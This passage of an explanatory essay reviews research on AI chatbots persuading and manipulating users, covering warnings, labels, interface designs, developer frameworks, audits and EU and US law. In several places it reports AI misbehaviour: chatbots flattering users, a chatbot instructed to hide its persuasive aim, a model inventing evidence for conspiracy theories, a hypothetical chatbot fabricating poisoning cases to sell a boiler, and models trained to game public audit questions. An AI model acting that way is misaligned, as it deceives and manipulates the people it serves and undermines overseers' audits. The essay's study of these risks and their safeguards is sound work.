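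Lange's advice to reconsider when another reliable AI disagrees offers little protection if the systems make the same mistakes. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how the six models changed people's views on any topic, after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also cite earlier research showing that different models tend to have similar political biases. The three leading models that Marcoccia and colleagues tested all got the same film question wrong.

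*DeliberationBench* does not show that people who consult similar models end up with similar opinions. After the policy conversations with AI, the standard deviation of opinion on each question rose slightly, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the original polls, deliberation had reduced it by 0.13 points. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations with AI.

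The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group, so this is only weak evidence that chatbots push people's opinions apart. But it counts against the idea that a ten-minute conversation makes people think alike. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than human opponents to tell people what they want to hear, though they didn't test this.

A shared influence doesn't have to bring opinions together. If one voter rates a tax at 3 and another at 7, and a chatbot moves both up by a point, they remain four points apart. If the chatbot was wrong, both have the same new error. Surveys that measure only the spread of opinion would not detect this shift. They would also not detect people starting to use the same arguments or overlook the same questions, which might happen over years of use.

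*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns that using a centralized AI system to police misinformation can make people too confident in a fallible authority, whether an AI or a panel of experts. The paper recommends AI that supports public argument among many human intermediaries, who can challenge one another's mistakes.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than such worries assume. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Most propaganda therefore persuades only people who were already inclined to accept it. If anything, he thinks people are too hard to influence. His view fits the findings that eight weeks of covert argument about basic income had a tiny effect, and that many of the changes in opinion produced by chatbots faded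 quickly.

But these defenses are weakest when a person has no existing belief to compare with the answer and no reason to doubt the source. Many questions people ask chatbots are like that, including the film questions on which "I don't know" answers almost vanished. Mercier's argument is a good reason to doubt that a popular chatbot could reverse a nation's views on abortion, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people would believe a mistake repeated to millions of them on a subject few had ever thought about.

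## Which safeguards work

A good safeguard makes people less likely to accept a chatbot's false or slanted claims without making them less likely to accept its true ones, so researchers have to measure both. If people tend to believe a chatbot's mistakes about unfamiliar subjects, making them more suspicious of chatbots could help, but suspicious people also reject true answers.

Suppose a chatbot makes 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and a user believes 90% of each. The table uses invented figures to compare two warnings.

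| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Warning that makes her doubt everything | 36 | 9 | 47 |
| Warning that makes her doubt mostly false claims | 70 | 9 | 81 |

Both warnings halve the number of false claims she believes. They would look equally good in a study that tested only false claims, even though the first leaves her worse off than no warning. Few experiments on safeguards have tested both true and false claims.

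### Warnings and lessons for users

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested a few-sentence warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. GPT-4.1 then argued with 1,992 Americans about housing, and Grok 4.5 argued with another 1,216 about one of 15 political questions.

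This general warning produced the 46% reduction in persuasion mentioned earlier. It reduced persuasion by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second, where the result was on the edge of statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference.

Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion in particular. But someone can trust AI in general and still reject a true claim after reading a warning. None of the chatbots in these experiments was correcting a factual error, and the researchers say the warning might work differently with one that was. People read the warning just before the conversation, so its effect might fade after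 a week, or after they had seen it a hundred times.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows how a warning can block useful corrections. The experiment involved 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds, with instructions not to make up evidence.

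Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale after the conversation. Others first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed, and saw a photo of Sam Altman with one of that party's leaders. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Of this group, 22% gave up the misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who weren't warned. They also wrote more and argued back more.

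Republicans read a warning that the model leaned left, and Democrats read one that it leaned right, so the warnings couldn't have helped anyone work out which of the model's claims were wrong. A politician could use the same tactic to make supporters ignore accurate corrections.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a neutral warning that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. It made no detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a reduction in persuasion of up to about 16%. Orchinik and Rand's general warning didn't name a side either, but it roughly halved persuasion. Their warning may have worked better because it suggested that someone might be using the model to manipulate the reader, while the neutral one described a flaw that developers were trying to fix. The two experiments also covered different topics, so researchers would need to test both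 warnings in one experiment to know whether the wording made the difference.

A longer lesson might teach people to tell good requests from bad ones. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing between replies as a reward system would. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended a featured hotel.

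The game reduced the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. If half of the video group went along, a 42% reduction in odds would mean about 37% of the game group did. Fewer people in the game group gave to the swindler, but fewer also gave to the charity, so the game seems to have made people more resistant in general. Among those who did pay, the game group gave the charity more than the video group did ($72 compared with $63) and the swindler less ($43 compared with $61). Fan and colleagues see this as a sign of better judgment, but the comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay, so the people being compared may have differed in other ways.

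Practice with AI may not teach people to judge information without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real and discussed their answers with an AI over a month. The conversations reduced belief in false news but built no lasting skill at recognizing it.

Wang and Kantarcioglu give the usual advice to check important answers elsewhere, especially on medical and legal questions. This is sensible, but they did not test whether people given the advice follow it.

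### Labels on AI text

Labeling text as AI-generated does little to reduce its persuasive effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which policy messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label naming a human or an AI as the author believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

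Earlier research was less consistent. Rogiers and colleagues describe two studies. In one, people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. In another, people preferred to act on a chatbot's legal advice over a lawyer's until they learned its source. A label may matter more when people would otherwise assume they were hearing from a human professional.

People talking with a chatbot learn little from an "AI-generated" label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had a chatbot argue for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults, presented as outreach from a campaign. The conversations moved people toward the policy by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered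 one.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue for and how to persuade people, and told it to hide that it was trying to. This group moved by only 6.3 points. The benefit appeared on all 60 policy issues, although the researchers had chosen issues on which people are relatively easy to persuade.

The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most. Learning that a chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose might put people off more than learning the purpose itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that people may get used to such notices, and that a dishonest operator can misstate its purpose. Even honest operators have a reason not to disclose their instructions, because people who saw them supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The researchers therefore want disclosure to be compulsory and open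 to audit.

Disclosing a commercial aim may not be enough. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels.

### Interfaces that make people think first

Designers can change when and how a user sees an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. But people who already enjoyed hard thinking benefited more, and the designs that helped most got the worst ratings. A company that removes such steps because users dislike them may therefore increase over-reliance.

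Answering first also gives users something to compare with the chatbot's answer. If a user writes down that a bill will be about £200 and the chatbot gives £2,000, she has a reason to look again. Answering first helps less when users have no idea what the answer should be, as with the obscure film questions.

A chatbot can also express uncertainty. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people answering medical questions, some of whom had help from an AI search tool. When the tool began its answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. More impersonal wording had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. To be useful, these phrases have to appear mostly on answers that are likely to be wrong, because a phrase that appears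 on every answer becomes another blanket warning.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources are one of the few features known to reduce reliance specifically when the answer is wrong. They can still fail if people don't open them, or if the cited article is real but doesn't support the claim.

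Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several AI personas side by side, each with a different point of view, so the user has to compare them. Their paper is a review of other research, and they call for experiments with real users. The personas would typically run on the same model, so they might share its factual errors while appearing to confirm one another. They also cite evidence that personas can drift out of character within about eight turns of conversation.

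### What developers test and forbid

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks in its most advanced models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that would reasonably lead to more severe harm than would occur without generative AI. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold to the public, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards.

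Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the threshold, reasoning that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and society can defend itself. The slow pace gives people time to respond only if somebody notices the manipulation, and users often don't.

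The company has published its testing method. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies measured how often a model tried manipulative tactics and how often it changed people's beliefs or behavior. Models tried manipulative tactics most often when told to manipulate, and were least effective on health topics. Success in one area didn't predict success in another, so a developer can't test a model on investment advice and assume it is safe for medical advice.

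OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of the four risks in the first version. The revised framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

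The small effect of covert persuasion in ordinary use gives some support to OpenAI's decision to remove the persuasion category from its framework. However, a political slant spread over hundreds of millions of users could matter without meeting the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI also gave up a public commitment to measure persuasive ability and to add safeguards when it passed a set level.

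In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat any influence it wouldn't want to disclose as a warning sign. Such rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 readily argued for conspiracy theories when permitted to invent evidence.

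### Repeated checks by outsiders

Outside researchers can check whether a developer's rules work and keep working. Kowal and colleagues published a test of whether models will promote harmful ideas in August 2025 and repeated it with newer models in February 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved, but Google's had become worse, even though Google had added manipulation to its tracked risks a few months earlier. These facts are compatible because Google's threshold concerns how much harm a model could do, while the outside test measures what it will do when asked.

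An auditor could check for slant in a similar way, by sending a chatbot the same political questions every month. Because answers vary by chance, the auditor has to ask many times. If a chatbot mentions the incumbent first in half its answers, the auditor needs about 385 answers on each date to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 60%. With 40 answers a month, the auditor would usually miss the change.

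Auditors also have to use accounts like those of real users, as the Princeton researchers did before the midterms, because a chatbot's memory can change its answers. They should keep some of their questions secret, since a developer can train its model to answer public questions well without improving anything else.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has four main conditions:

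- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These are meant to distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

A chatbot that invented cases of carbon monoxide poisoning to sell a man a new boiler would probably meet the first three conditions. A court would then have to decide whether the cost of an unnecessary boiler is significant harm. The ban excludes much influence on opinions, because a change of belief isn't enough without a decision and likely harm. If a slanted summary of two candidates changed someone's vote, it would be hard to identify a significant harm to that person. Honest, factual persuasion remains legal, even when the chatbot makes more claims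 than anyone could check.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50, a separate part of the Act, has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. This kind of disclosure made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest adding something closer to the EU's political advertising rules, which don't cover chatbots. Those rules require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they use any personal data to target people.

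The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce. Its definition includes strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, a group that would arguably include the person in charge of Hinton's off switch. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it, agreeing in Europe to assess a risk it no longer tracks in its own framework. The code largely lets developers choose their own tests and acceptable risk levels.

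American state laws are narrower. Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide their artificial identity to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote, but a bot that clearly discloses what it is remains legal under that law. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developing or using AI with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes. Neither law would stop an openly labeled chatbot from giving slanted answers about an election.

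Covert influence is the hardest kind for regulators to detect, but Velez and colleagues found that it was also weak, which they consider somewhat reassuring. They argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers.

### Would limits also block useful persuasion?

A chatbot can use the same skill to talk people out of a conspiracy theory or into one. A rule that made chatbots less persuasive would protect some people from lies and leave others believing them. The warnings about political bias had this problem. Lowering trust in AI would probably have it too, because Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions.

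Their instruction to use only accurate arguments was more selective. It made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as good at debunking them. The share of false claims fell from 23% to 6% when the model argued for a theory and stayed at about 4% when it argued against one. This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can reduce harmful persuasion without blocking useful corrections.

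The instruction doesn't stop a model from making misleading arguments from true facts, and it doesn't correct the model's factual errors. An operator can also leave it out. A developer can build the same restraint into the model itself, as GPT-5.2's behavior suggests, but someone who downloads an open model can retrain it to remove the restraint.

Corrections afterward can also help. In the same research, after ordinary GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, people had a second conversation that identified and rebutted the false claims it had made. Their belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. In a later experiment, a second conversation of this kind didn't undo the effect of a first one that debunked a conspiracy theory. Outside an experiment, though, someone would first have to find the people a chatbot had misled and persuade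 them to listen.

On many political questions there is no false belief to correct, so a rule about accuracy can't settle which side a chatbot should take. Disclosure is more useful there because nobody has to decide who is right. But it can also make honest campaigns less persuasive. If a health service used a chatbot to encourage vaccination and published its instructions, the chatbot might lose about half its effect, assuming people reacted as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. People might also think worse of the health service, although disclosure would be less risky if the instructions didn't tell the chatbot to hide its purpose.
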